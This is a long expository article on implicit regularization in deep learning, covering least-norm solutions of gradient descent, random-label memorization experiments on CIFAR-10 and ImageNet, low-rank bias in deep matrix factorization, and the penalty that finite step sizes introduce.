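# Implicit Regularization in Deep Networks and the Evidence for It in Trained Image Models

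## What implicit regularization means and why it became a question

Implicit regularization is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others when all of them fit the training data equally well and score the same on the training objective. Many papers call it implicit bias. It matters most for deep neural networks, which usually have far more adjustable parameters than training examples. Such a network could fit its examples in countless ways, most of which would be useless on new data. Training tends to find one of the useful ones, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to work out why.

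### Networks, training and convolutional layers

A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, and the weights determine which images get which scores. Training starts from weights drawn at random, the initialization, and from a loss, a number that measures how badly the current outputs match the labels of the training examples. Gradient descent then repeats a single move. It computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

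w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of all weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation than using the whole training set. After training, researchers measure how well the network generalizes, meaning how well it performs on examples it was not trained on.

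A network is over-parameterized when it has enough weights to fit the training data in many different ways. In *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) describes the puzzle that most solutions that fit the data do not generalize, yet gradient-based training seems to reach the ones that do.

Much of the work on this question uses convolutional networks, which are designed for images. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer has far fewer weights and reuses them. It slides a small grid of weights called a kernel, often 3 by 3, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the kernel's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid. Images and layer outputs consist of several such grids, called channels (a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue). Each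 kernel links one input channel to one output channel, and all the kernels that feed the same output channel make up a filter. A layer that turns 3 channels into 64 with 3-by-3 kernels therefore has 64 filters, 192 kernels and 1,728 kernel weights.

The stride is the distance the kernel moves at each step. Padding is a border, usually of zeros, that the layer adds around its input so that the kernel can be centered on the edge pixels too. Both affect the size of the output. In the simplest case in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016), a 3-by-3 kernel with stride 1 and no padding fits in two positions along each side of a 4-by-4 input, so the output is 2 by 2. One ring of zeros would keep it at 4 by 4. Stride and padding are design choices, and they can affect the weights in ways that someone later mistakes for a result of training.

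### Explicit regularizers, implicit regularization and inductive bias

An explicit regularizer is something people add on purpose to restrain a model. Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero at each step, which under plain gradient descent is the same as adding a penalty on the weights' squared size. Dropout sets random parts of a layer's output to zero during training. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops.

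Implicit regularization is any preference for some solutions over others that remains when no explicit regularizer is added. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, traces it to the training algorithm, the initialization, the path training takes and the parameterization, meaning how the weights enter the function. Zhao also warns that the word "regularization" does not guarantee a benefit. The procedure behaves as if it favoured some solutions, and whether this helps depends on the data.

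*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes "as if" precise by searching for a function R such that minimizing L + R would end at the same weights that training on the loss L alone has reached. At those weights the gradients of L and R must cancel, so ∇R = −∇L, and any gradient of L that remains when training stops carries information about R. The method recovers penalties that the researchers planted in small models, and it finds the known effect of stopping gradient descent early, which resembles a penalty on squared weights. Rudoler and colleagues built it because exact theory mostly covers simple tasks, shallow or linear models and idealized algorithms.

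The line between implicit and explicit regularization is not always clear. Rudoler and colleagues count dropout as implicit because its penalty isn't written into the loss. But people add dropout to restrain a model, and by that measure it is explicit.

Implicit regularization is a form of inductive bias, which covers every assumption that leads a learner to one pattern over another when the data allow both. Every learner needs such assumptions, because a finite set of examples never settles the answer for a new input. Explicit penalties and limits on what a model can express are also inductive biases. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes hard restrictions from soft preferences. A convolutional layer has a hard restriction, since it cannot use different weights at different positions. A high-degree polynomial with a heavier penalty on its higher powers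 has a soft preference, since it can bend as much as the data require but stays straight when the data lie on a line. Implicit regularization is soft in this sense, because the model can still represent other solutions, but training does not arrive at them.

### The smallest example

Take a model with two weights, x and y, and a single training example, which the model fits exactly when x + 2y = 5. The points (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all do the job, as does every other point on the line through them. Let the loss be half the squared error:

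L = ½(x + 2y − 5)²

If r is the error x + 2y − 5, the gradient of the loss is (r, 2r), or r times (1, 2). The gradient's length changes with the error, but it always lies along (1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights along that direction.

The weights start at (0, 0), and the step size is 0.1. The error is −5, and the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The error is now −2.5, and the second step moves them to (0.75, 1.5). Every step halves the error, and the weights converge to (1, 2). This is the solution of least norm, meaning the one closest to the origin, at a distance of √5 or about 2.24, because the line from the origin to (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line of solutions. The weights converge to it even though the loss has no term that favors small weights.

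If the weights start at (3, 0) instead, the initial error is −2. The first step leads to (3.2, 0.4), the second to (3.3, 0.6), and the weights settle at (3.4, 0.8). This solution fits the example just as well, but its norm is about 3.49, far from the smallest possible. It is instead the solution closest to the starting point, at a distance of about 0.89, compared with 1 for the nearby solution (3, 1).

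The starting point (3, 0) is the sum of (0.6, 1.2), which lies along (1, 2), and (2.4, −1.2), which is parallel to the line of solutions. Training changes the first piece to (1, 2). It leaves the second unchanged because moving parallel to the line does not change the error, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Training therefore ends at (1, 2) + (2.4, −1.2) = (3.4, 0.8). More generally, training preserves the part of the initialization that the data do not constrain.

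The argument carries over to any number of weights. For a linear model with data matrix A and targets b, the gradient of the squared loss is Aᵀ(Aw − b), a combination of the rows of A. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the span of those rows. Every other solution differs from the endpoint by a nonzero vector z with Az = 0. Since z is perpendicular to every row, it is also perpendicular to the endpoint, and adding it makes the solution longer. Zhao gives this proof, and Vardi states the general version, in which linear regression ends at the zero-loss solution closest to the initialization.

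The same solution can be reached with an explicit penalty. Adding ½λ(x² + y²) to the loss, known as ridge regression, moves the minimum to 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). As λ approaches zero, this minimum approaches (1, 2), the point that gradient descent from zero reaches without a penalty. The loss has the same curvature and zero slope at every point on the line, so neither quantity can distinguish one solution from another. Matching gradients at the endpoint, as Rudoler and colleagues do, would reveal no penalty in this case, even though gradient descent from zero leads to one particular solution.

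Changing how the weights enter the model also changes the solution. If we write x as u² and y as v² and run gradient descent on u and v in very small steps, the fitting condition is still x + 2y = 5, but x and y can no longer be negative. Each coordinate now changes at a speed proportional to its current size, so whichever gets ahead pulls further ahead. Here y multiplies at twice the exponential rate of x. If x and y both start at 0.001, they end near x = 0.05 and y = 2.48. As the starting values shrink, the endpoint approaches (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum among the allowed solutions, 2.5 against 3 for (1, 2). The optimizer and the data are the same as before, but the solution is now sparse instead of evenly spread. Zhao proves the general form of this result, and a matrix version yields low-rank solutions.

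It is less clear how much of this holds in real networks. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the sparse case to models that multiply any number of such weights together, and to the finite steps and random batches of practical training, where the step size influences which solution training reaches. Ordinary networks also contain a nonlinear function between layers, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. For these networks, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an approximate version of the least-norm result for high-dimensional data.

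### The random-label experiment

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) had raised the question from experiments in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), without any explicit regularizer. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as they added more units, although by the textbook account the extra freedom should have caused overfitting, since it could no longer improve the fit. The test error also kept falling on a smaller version of the task in which they made five percent of the labels random. They suggested that the optimization favored solutions of low complexity, perhaps of small norm, an effect they called "implicit regularization".

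Two years later, an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* made the problem famous. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. An image of a frog might now be labeled "truck", and it kept that label throughout training. The labels therefore carried no information about what the images showed. The researchers then trained standard networks on these labels with the same settings they had used for the true ones.

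The networks fitted the random labels. One was a small version of Inception, a convolutional design that runs 1-by-1 and 3-by-3 kernels side by side. It had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 per training image. With true labels, its test accuracy was 89.05% when trained with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. With random labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on AlexNet, an older convolutional design, and on fully connected networks.

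| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels, no cropping or weight decay | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
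| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

(Batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs within each batch. Its designers did not mean it as a regularizer, although it often acts like one.)

Zhang and colleagues found that random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were randomized, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones, so the networks were learning from the remaining signal while memorizing the noise.

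The result also held at larger scale on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of random training labels with no explicit regularizer, and 91.18% with dropout and weight decay. The one exception was AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, so an explicit penalty can block memorization in at least some networks. This does not show that the penalty explains why AlexNet generalizes, because the network scored 76.07% on true labels without it and 77.36% with it.

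### What the experiment rules out and what it leaves open

Randomizing the labels leaves the architecture, the number of weights, the optimizer and the images unchanged, but test accuracy drops from 85.75% to chance. A quantity that has the same value in both runs therefore cannot explain good generalization. The number of weights is one such quantity. Another is Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory of how well a family of models can fit random labels. If the family can fit them perfectly, the measure gives no useful guarantee on test error. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can shift when one example changes, also fails because it takes no account of the labels. Ease of training doesn't explain generalization either, since the networks were nearly as easy to train on random labels.

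Zhang and colleagues also concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. That is a fair summary of the CIFAR-10 results, where weight decay made almost no difference to Inception's accuracy once cropping was in place (89.05% with it, 89.31% without). The claim that explicit regularization is unnecessary is harder to support on ImageNet, where removing all explicit regularizers cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%. That is still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but an 18-point drop is large for something treated as a matter of tuning.

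The architecture, the optimizer and the data could each still help explain why these networks generalize. Among the networks without cropping or weight decay, small Inception scored 85.75%, AlexNet 76.07% and the three-layer fully connected network 52.39%, even though the fully connected network had the most weights. Something about convolutional design therefore matters a great deal, although all three designs can memorize. (The comparison is imperfect because Inception started with a larger step size than the others.) The data matter too, since random labels changed the outcome. The experiment provides almost no evidence about the optimizer, because every run used SGD. Neyshabur and colleagues had tried a method that uses the full training set at every step and got almost identical results, which is evidence against random batches being the cause in their small networks. Later work replaced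 gradient descent with random guessing.

Wilson disputes that any of this requires rethinking. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model with no hidden layers to train, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result with partly random labels: it fits every training label, and its test performance degrades steadily as the share of random labels rises. Linear models can behave in the same way. Wilson also points to old theory that copes well with the experiment. Give every possible function h a prior weight P(h) before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

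test error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

If short descriptions get high prior weight, a trained network that compresses into a small file gets a strong generalization guarantee, however many weights it has. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels cannot be compressed that far, so it gets no useful guarantee. This difference meets a requirement from a 2021 follow-up by Zhang's group, which Wilson quotes, that a good measure of generalization must give different results on natural and randomized data. One such bound caps the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

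This bound is a strong reply to the claim that theory had no account of generalization, but it does not explain why training selects simple functions. It applies to whatever function training has produced and is tighter when that function is simple. Wilson suggests that simple solutions occupy much more of the space of possible weight settings, so almost any search would find one, and that this advantage grows with the size of the network. Wilson calls the reason for this growth an open question.

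### Four checks on a claim of implicit regularization

Finding an orderly pattern in a trained network is easy compared with showing where it came from. Four questions do most of the sorting.

Networks can have useful structure before training. Zhang and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images with a simple kernel method (a similarity-based classifier, unrelated to convolution kernels) and got 46% test error. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with randomly chosen filters, the error fell to 17%. To attribute useful features to training, researchers therefore have to compare the trained network with the same network before training. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave each training image a second, random label and trained one extra layer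 to predict it from the network's internal features, to measure how much the features had memorized about individual images. With a network trained on ImageNet's true labels, the extra layer got about 70% of the random labels right. It failed to fit them using the same network's features from before training, so the memorized detail came from training.

A trained network may also show a pattern because its designers built it in. A convolutional layer uses the same kernel everywhere, so if an image moves a little to the left, the layer's output grids move left too, more or less exactly. Finding that property in a trained convolutional network therefore reveals very little about training. Finding it in a vision transformer, which lacks the constraint, is more informative, and Wilson cites work in which trained transformers had the property to an even greater degree than convolutional networks.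 Explicit regularizers can also produce patterns. Training on mirrored copies of every image pushes a network toward left-right symmetry, and weight decay pushes it toward small weights, so a study that uses either one needs a run without it before crediting the result to implicit regularization.

Researchers can tell the remaining causes apart by changing the data or the training and checking whether the structure changes. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained sets of 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their initialization. With true labels, the 20 networks largely agreed about new images. With random labels, they agreed on the training images but disagreed on new ones, with increasing confidence as training went on, and the label each new image received depended on the initial weights. As in the (3, 0) example, the starting point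 determined what the labels left open. Attri and Guth take this as a sign that memorizing networks use no inductive bias, which seems too strong. Networks can disagree in their outputs and still share some regularity in their weights, which only examining the weights would reveal. A similar control can be applied to the training. Rudoler and colleagues propose replacing one feature of training with the penalty they have estimated and checking whether the network ends at the same weights.

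The last question is whether the structure helps the network generalize or only accompanies good generalization. A smaller norm, for example, does not always mean a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues computed the least-norm fit on the raw pixels of MNIST and got a solution with a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a standard filtering step on the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Correlations cannot settle this sort of question, so Becker and colleagues intervened by turning their measure of memorization into a penalty and training networks to memorize less. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, even a light penalty lowered it. The two runs used different architectures as well as different data, so they do not establish which of the two reversed the effect. Becker and colleagues suspect the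 data, because when a kind of image appears only once or twice in training, memorizing it may be the only way to classify the next one correctly.

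## Low-rank solutions to matrix completion without a rank penalty

A preference for simple solutions is hard to study in photographs because researchers have no agreed measure of how simple a set of labeled photographs is. Matrix completion has such a measure. The learner is given a table of numbers with most of its entries hidden and has to fill them in. The known entries are the training data, and the average error on the hidden entries is the test error. Film ratings are a common example, with one row per viewer and one column per film.

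The known entries alone place no limits on the hidden ones, so recovering the hidden entries requires assuming that the full table has some structure. Researchers usually assume it has low rank.

### Rank, singular values and the nuclear norm

A matrix has rank 1 when every row is a multiple of the same row. A ratings table would have rank 1 if each film had a single quality score and viewers differed only in how generously they scaled it. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, and the singular value decomposition is one particular way to write that sum:

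W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's are vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The σ's are the singular values, which are never negative and give the strength of each piece. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, count r(2d − r) degrees of freedom in a d-by-d matrix of rank r. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 therefore takes 975 numbers to specify instead of 10,000, so a modest share of its entries could be enough to determine the rest.

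Rank is hard to work with directly. A singular value of 0.0001 adds as much to it as one of 100, and finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits a set of entries is computationally hard in the worst case. The usual substitute is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which can be minimized efficiently. If the hidden matrix has low rank and enough of its entries are known, then under certain technical conditions the matrix that minimizes the nuclear norm is exactly the hidden one. But a matrix with a smaller nuclear norm can have a higher rank. The 2-by-2 identity matrix has rank 2 and nuclear norm 2, while a matrix with a 3 in one corner and zeros elsewhere has rank 1 and nuclear norm 3.

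### Products of matrices as deep linear networks

If we treat every entry of W as a weight and run gradient descent on half the squared error over the known entries, we learn nothing about the hidden ones. A hidden entry does not affect the loss, so it keeps its starting value, like the unconstrained part of the weights in the x + 2y = 5 example.

The alternative is to write W as a product of N factors and train the factors:

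W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁

A network with no nonlinear function between its layers multiplies the input by W₁, then multiplies the result by W₂, and so on, so the whole network amounts to a single matrix W, the product of the layers' matrices. Researchers call this a deep linear network, and N is its depth. If the factors of a 100-by-100 matrix are themselves 100 by 100, the product can be any 100-by-100 matrix, so the factorization doesn't limit the rank. (Narrowing a middle layer to 5 units would cap the rank at 5.) With full-size factors, depth changes only the path that gradient descent takes, not the set of matrices the model can represent.

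In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues reported that gradient descent on two full-sized factors tended to end at low-rank matrices when the factors started near zero and the steps were small, although the loss contained no term for rank.

### Why large singular values grow faster

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how each singular value of the product moves during training. In the limit of very small steps,

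dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · g

where g is the rate at which the loss would fall if that singular value alone increased. Without a factorization, N is 1, the exponent is 0 and the singular value moves at speed g. The exponent is 1 for two factors, 4/3 for three and 3/2 for four, and it approaches 2 as the depth grows.

The exponent comes from the chain rule, as the scalar case shows. Suppose the factors are N equal numbers w, so that σ = w^N. A small change in one factor changes σ by w^(N − 1) times as much, so the gradient for that factor contains w^(N − 1). When gradient descent moves the factor, the effect on σ is multiplied by w^(N − 1) again. All N factors contribute equally, so σ moves at a speed of N · w^(2N − 2) · g. Since w = σ^(1/N), this equals N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · g.

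The argument also applies to matrices if the factors start out balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ and likewise for every other neighboring pair. Each factor's singular values are then the Nth roots of the product's singular values, and the singular vectors of neighboring factors align. Very small gradient steps preserve balance, and random weights near zero are approximately balanced.

At depth 2, a singular value of 0.001 moves 1,000 times more slowly than a singular value of 1 with the same g. The ratio is 10,000 at depth 3 and about 32,000 at depth 4. Small values therefore stay small for a long time while larger ones grow. The same thing happens in the earlier example with x = u² and y = v², which is the depth-2 case with numbers in place of matrices.

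Arora and colleagues point out that for depth 3 or more, running gradient descent directly on W with a penalty added to the loss cannot reproduce these dynamics exactly. The "as if" penalty of the previous section might still describe where training ends in some cases, but not the path W takes to get there.

### A worked case with every entry known

Take depth 2 and a symmetric target matrix with singular values 4 and 1 and no negative eigenvalues. Every entry is known, and both factors start as the same small multiple of the identity matrix. The singular vectors then never rotate, so each singular value s follows its own equation:

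ds/dt = 2s(target − s)

Here 2s is the factor N · σ^(2 − 2/N) at depth 2, and target − s is g. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give the exact solution. For a target m and a starting value a,

s(t) = am / (a + (m − a)e^(−2mt))

so s reaches half its target at t = ln(m/a − 1) / 2m. With both singular values starting at 0.001, this gives about 1.04 for the target of 4 and 3.45 for the target of 1.

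| Time | Singular value with target 4 | Singular value with target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1.04 | 2.0 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.05 |
| 3.45 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.96 |

At t = 2 the product is close to a rank-1 matrix. Without the factorization, the equation would be ds/dt = target − s, and both singular values would reach half their targets at about t = 0.69. At depth 3 the gap between the half-way times widens, with the larger value reaching half its target at about t = 2.4 and the smaller at about t = 9.1. When the larger value is half-way, the smaller one has only grown from 0.001 to about 0.002.

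Because every entry is known, only one matrix fits, and training always ends with singular values of 4 and 1. The equation gives the order in which the network learns them, and the result has low rank only if someone stops training before the network learns the second. When some entries are hidden, many matrices fit, and training can match all the known entries before the smaller singular values have grown.

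Li and colleagues made this precise by comparing gradient descent with Greedy Low-Rank Learning, a procedure that starts with a rank-1 matrix and uses gradient descent to lower the loss as far as it can. If a higher rank could lower the loss further, the procedure adds a rank-1 piece in the direction where the loss falls fastest, then runs gradient descent again. They proved that for depth 2, under some technical assumptions, gradient descent from vanishingly small weights follows the same path. In simulations on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known, the two paths moved closer together as they shrank the initial weights.

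### Experiments at depths 2, 3 and 4

Arora and colleagues tested the effect of depth on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. They revealed a random subset of the entries and trained full-sized factorizations of depth 2, 3 and 4, with a step size of 0.001 and random initial weights whose standard deviation was also 0.001. When they revealed many entries, all three depths recovered the matrix well. When they revealed few, depths 3 and 4 had almost the same errors on the hidden entries, and both had much smaller errors than depth 2.

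They also computed the matrix of least nuclear norm that fits the same entries. When many entries were known, this matrix and the result of every factorization matched the true matrix. When few were known, the factorizations produced matrices with a higher nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the minimum-norm matrix, and the gap was wider at depth 3 than at depth 2. Effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum, so two equal singular values give 2 and one dominant value gives a number near 1. Taking smaller steps made no noticeable difference. Dividing the initial weights by 2 and by 4 pushed the depth-2 results further toward low rank but did not change the depth-3 results.

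Arora and colleagues tracked the singular values during training on a rank-5 matrix with 2,000 known entries. At depths 2 and 3, each value grew slowly near zero and then rose quickly, with a sharper turn at depth 3. They saw the same pattern on 10,000 MovieLens ratings, which fill less than 1% of a table of 943 viewers and 1,682 films. Both experiments used depth 1, which has no factorization, as a control, and the large gaps between singular values did not appear there.

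In this control, the optimizer, the loss and the set of possible matrices are the same at depth 1 as at depth 3, so gradient descent alone does not produce the preference for low rank. It arises when gradient descent acts on a product of small factors, though a separate experiment is needed to test whether random guesses at the factors would work as well. The preference helps here because the hidden matrix has low rank.

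Chou and colleagues report a similar experiment that used random weighted sums of entries instead of single entries. The hidden matrices were 20 by 20 with rank 2, so each had 76 degrees of freedom. Factorizations of depth 3 and 4 began to succeed with barely more than 76 measurements, while depth 2 needed considerably more.

### The dispute over norms and rank

To explain these low-rank solutions, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on two full-sized factors converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm if the steps and initial weights are small enough. This would have been the matrix counterpart of the least-norm result for linear regression.

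The proof applies only when the measurements commute. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of W, with the weights collected in a symmetric matrix A, and A₁A₂ = A₂A₁ must hold for every pair of these matrices. The factors start at a multiple of the identity, and the result holds in the limit as that multiple goes to zero. The proof also assumes that training converges to a solution with zero loss. Because the measurements commute, the eigenvectors of W stay fixed and only its eigenvalues change, which reduces the problem to single numbers like those in the worked case.

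Requiring the measurements to commute is very restrictive. Chou and colleagues note that at most d independent measurements of a d-by-d matrix can commute, while determining even a rank-1 matrix takes at least 2d − 1. Measurements of single entries generally don't commute. In a symmetric matrix, for example, the measurement of row 1, column 2 does not commute with that of row 2, column 3.

Arora and colleagues extended the proof to any number of factors, which made the conjecture look less plausible. If training minimized the nuclear norm at every depth, depth should not affect the solution, but it clearly did in their experiments.

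Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then gave a 2×2 example that can be checked by hand. The matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the hidden entry. Its determinant is −1 for every x, so its rank is always 2 and its singular values always multiply to 1. As x grows from 0, the matrix gets closer to rank 1. Both singular values are 1 at x = 0, but they are about 10.1 and 0.1 at x = 10, and about 100 and 0.01 at x = 100. Between x = 0 and x = 10, the effective rank falls from 2 to about 1.06 while the nuclear norm rises from 2 to about 10.2. Minimizing the nuclear norm gives x = 0, and keeping any other norm small also confines x to a bounded range, whereas lowering the effective rank means sending x to infinity.

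Razin and Cohen proved that fitting the known entries sends the hidden entry to infinity whenever the product of the factors starts with a positive determinant. Suppose the product has rows (a, b) and (c, d) during training, where a is the hidden entry. With very small steps, the determinant ad − bc never changes sign, so ad stays larger than bc. As training fits the known entries, b and c approach 1 and d approaches 0. Then a must exceed roughly 1/d, which is 100 when d is 0.01 and grows without limit as d approaches 0. The argument holds at any depth of 2 or more.

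The theorem covers only starts with a positive determinant, and a random start has one only half the time, however small the weights are. The theorem also assumes that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen proved that it does for two factors that start at a multiple of the identity. For other cases they relied on experiments, in which the hidden entry grew as the loss fell.

The same argument applies when x can stay finite. If the lower-right entry is 0.1 instead of 0, x must end at 10 or more. The nuclear norm is then at least 10.1, although x = 0.1 would fit the known entries with a nuclear norm of 2.

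Razin and Cohen acknowledged that their result does not strictly contradict the conjecture. The formal conjecture concerns symmetric factorizations, whose products have no negative eigenvalues, and it applies only when training converges. Li and colleagues refuted the conjecture in its general form with an example that meets both conditions, a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix. Its known entries are 100 in row 1, column 4 and in row 2, column 3, a 1 in row 1, column 3, and their mirror images. The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, but gradient descent from vanishingly small weights ends at a rank-1 completion with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

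Gradient descent tends to find low-rank solutions but does not always minimize rank. To rule out a family of norm-like measures that approximate rank, Arora and colleagues constructed a problem with commuting measurements in which a deep factorization ends at a matrix with two 1s on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which has rank 2. Adding 1 to each of the two off-diagonal entries that link the 1s leaves the measurements unchanged and gives a two-by-two block of 1s, which has the same nuclear norm but rank 1. Training from a multiple of the identity does not find this rank-1 solution, although such a perfectly symmetric start is unusual. The greedy account of Li and colleagues fits the evidence better than rank minimization does. In their account, training adds directions roughly one at a time and stops when the data fit, which often but not always gives the lowest possible rank.

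Growing norms also appear outside these constructed examples. In *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) observed that matrix factorization still favors approximately low-rank solutions when the factors grow without bound, a case that much of the theory excludes. As the factors grow, they tend to line up with a few directions. Hou and colleagues then limited the size of two outer factors and placed a diagonal matrix between them to carry the scale. In their experiments, this model reached truly low-rank solutions, while the ordinary factorization reached only approximately low-rank ones.

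### Small weights, small steps and no nonlinearity

The separation between singular values depends on a small start. If both values in the worked case begin at 0.5 instead of 0.001, the one with target 1 is already halfway there when training begins and has reached 0.62 by the time the other reaches 2, so no low-rank phase occurs. Greater depth relaxes this requirement. If a singular value starts at a, the time it spends near zero grows only with the logarithm of 1/a at depth 2, but with the cube root of 1/a at depth 3. Li and colleagues proved a general version of this advantage for identity initialization, at least for the early part of training. The advantage is consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that smaller initial weights changed the results at depth 2 but not at depth 3.

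Very small initial weights can also temporarily reduce accuracy. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained classifiers from small initial weights and saw accuracy rise early, while the loss had hardly changed, then fall sharply and recover much later. In linear networks, accuracy falls when one or a few singular values outgrow the rest, because the network then ranks the classes using too few directions. It recovers as more singular values grow. On MNIST, linear networks with two and three layers showed this dip, but a single-layer network trained from the same small scale did not, which again suggests that the factorization is responsible. Gusev and colleagues also constructed a simple task in which accuracy provably approaches 100%, falls to zero and returns to 100%.

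Most of the theory assumes steps so small that training is effectively continuous. In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, Wang and Chou (2026) studied finite steps with a fully known target and gave conditions under which training passes through a low-rank window, like the stretch around t = 2 in the worked case. The window opens once training has learned the larger eigenvalues and closes when the next one starts to grow, so it exists only if the gap between these eigenvalues is large enough for the chosen step size and initial weights. Small errors in the target shift when the window opens and closes but don't eliminate it. The steps must still be small. For two factors and a largest eigenvalue of 4, the underlying guarantee holds only for step sizes below 1/16.

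Chou and colleagues describe two-factor proofs for partly known matrices that no longer require the measurements to commute. These proofs instead require the measurements to roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, and the number of random measurements they need grows with the square of the rank. Matrix completion does not preserve size in this way, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is hidden has rank one but gives measurements of zero. The proofs also do not settle the dispute over norms, since under such a strong condition the lowest-rank solution also has the smallest nuclear norm. The corresponding result for three or more factors is still open.

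This theory differs from ordinary networks most in that it leaves out nonlinearity. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) write in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* that the mathematical theory of how low rank emerges in training covers almost only deep linear networks, although they also find low-rank weight changes in trained image classifiers. In *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, Razin (2024) extends the low-rank result to certain nonlinear convolutional networks by replacing matrices with tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions.

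ReLU networks show some related behavior. Gusev and colleagues saw the dip in accuracy in ReLU networks on MNIST and in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the share of hidden units that helped distinguish classes fell sharply near the bottom of the dip and rose again during the recovery. They do not claim that the singular-value mechanism explains this. Chou and colleagues describe another parallel in two-layer ReLU networks with small initial weights. Early in training, while the outputs are near zero, the weight vectors of many hidden units turn toward the same few directions, so a wide network acts like one with only a few units. The analysis no longer holds once the outputs become large, and the question remains open for ReLU networks with more than two layers.

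## How step size and batch noise steer training

Most of the theory on matrix products leaves out the larger steps and random batches used in practice. Both change the path the weights take during training and can change the solution they reach.

### The penalty that comes from finite steps

As the step size shrinks toward zero, gradient descent approaches a smooth path called gradient flow, on which the weights move at velocity −∇L. A step of finite size h leaves this path because it uses the gradient at its starting point the whole way, while the gradient along the curve keeps changing. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that the steps stay closer to the gradient flow of a modified loss:

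L(w) + (h/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

The extra term is the squared length of the gradient, so it acts as a penalty on steep places.

To see where it comes from, compare one step with gradient flow over a time h. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. Gradient descent changes the weights by −h∇L. Under gradient flow the velocity is −∇L, and it changes at the rate H∇L, so the weights change by

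−h∇L + (h²/2)H∇L

plus terms of order h³. Adding −(h/2)H∇L to the velocity cancels the second term. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this correction is exactly what a penalty of (h/4)‖∇L‖² produces. The error in a single step then falls from order h² to order h³.

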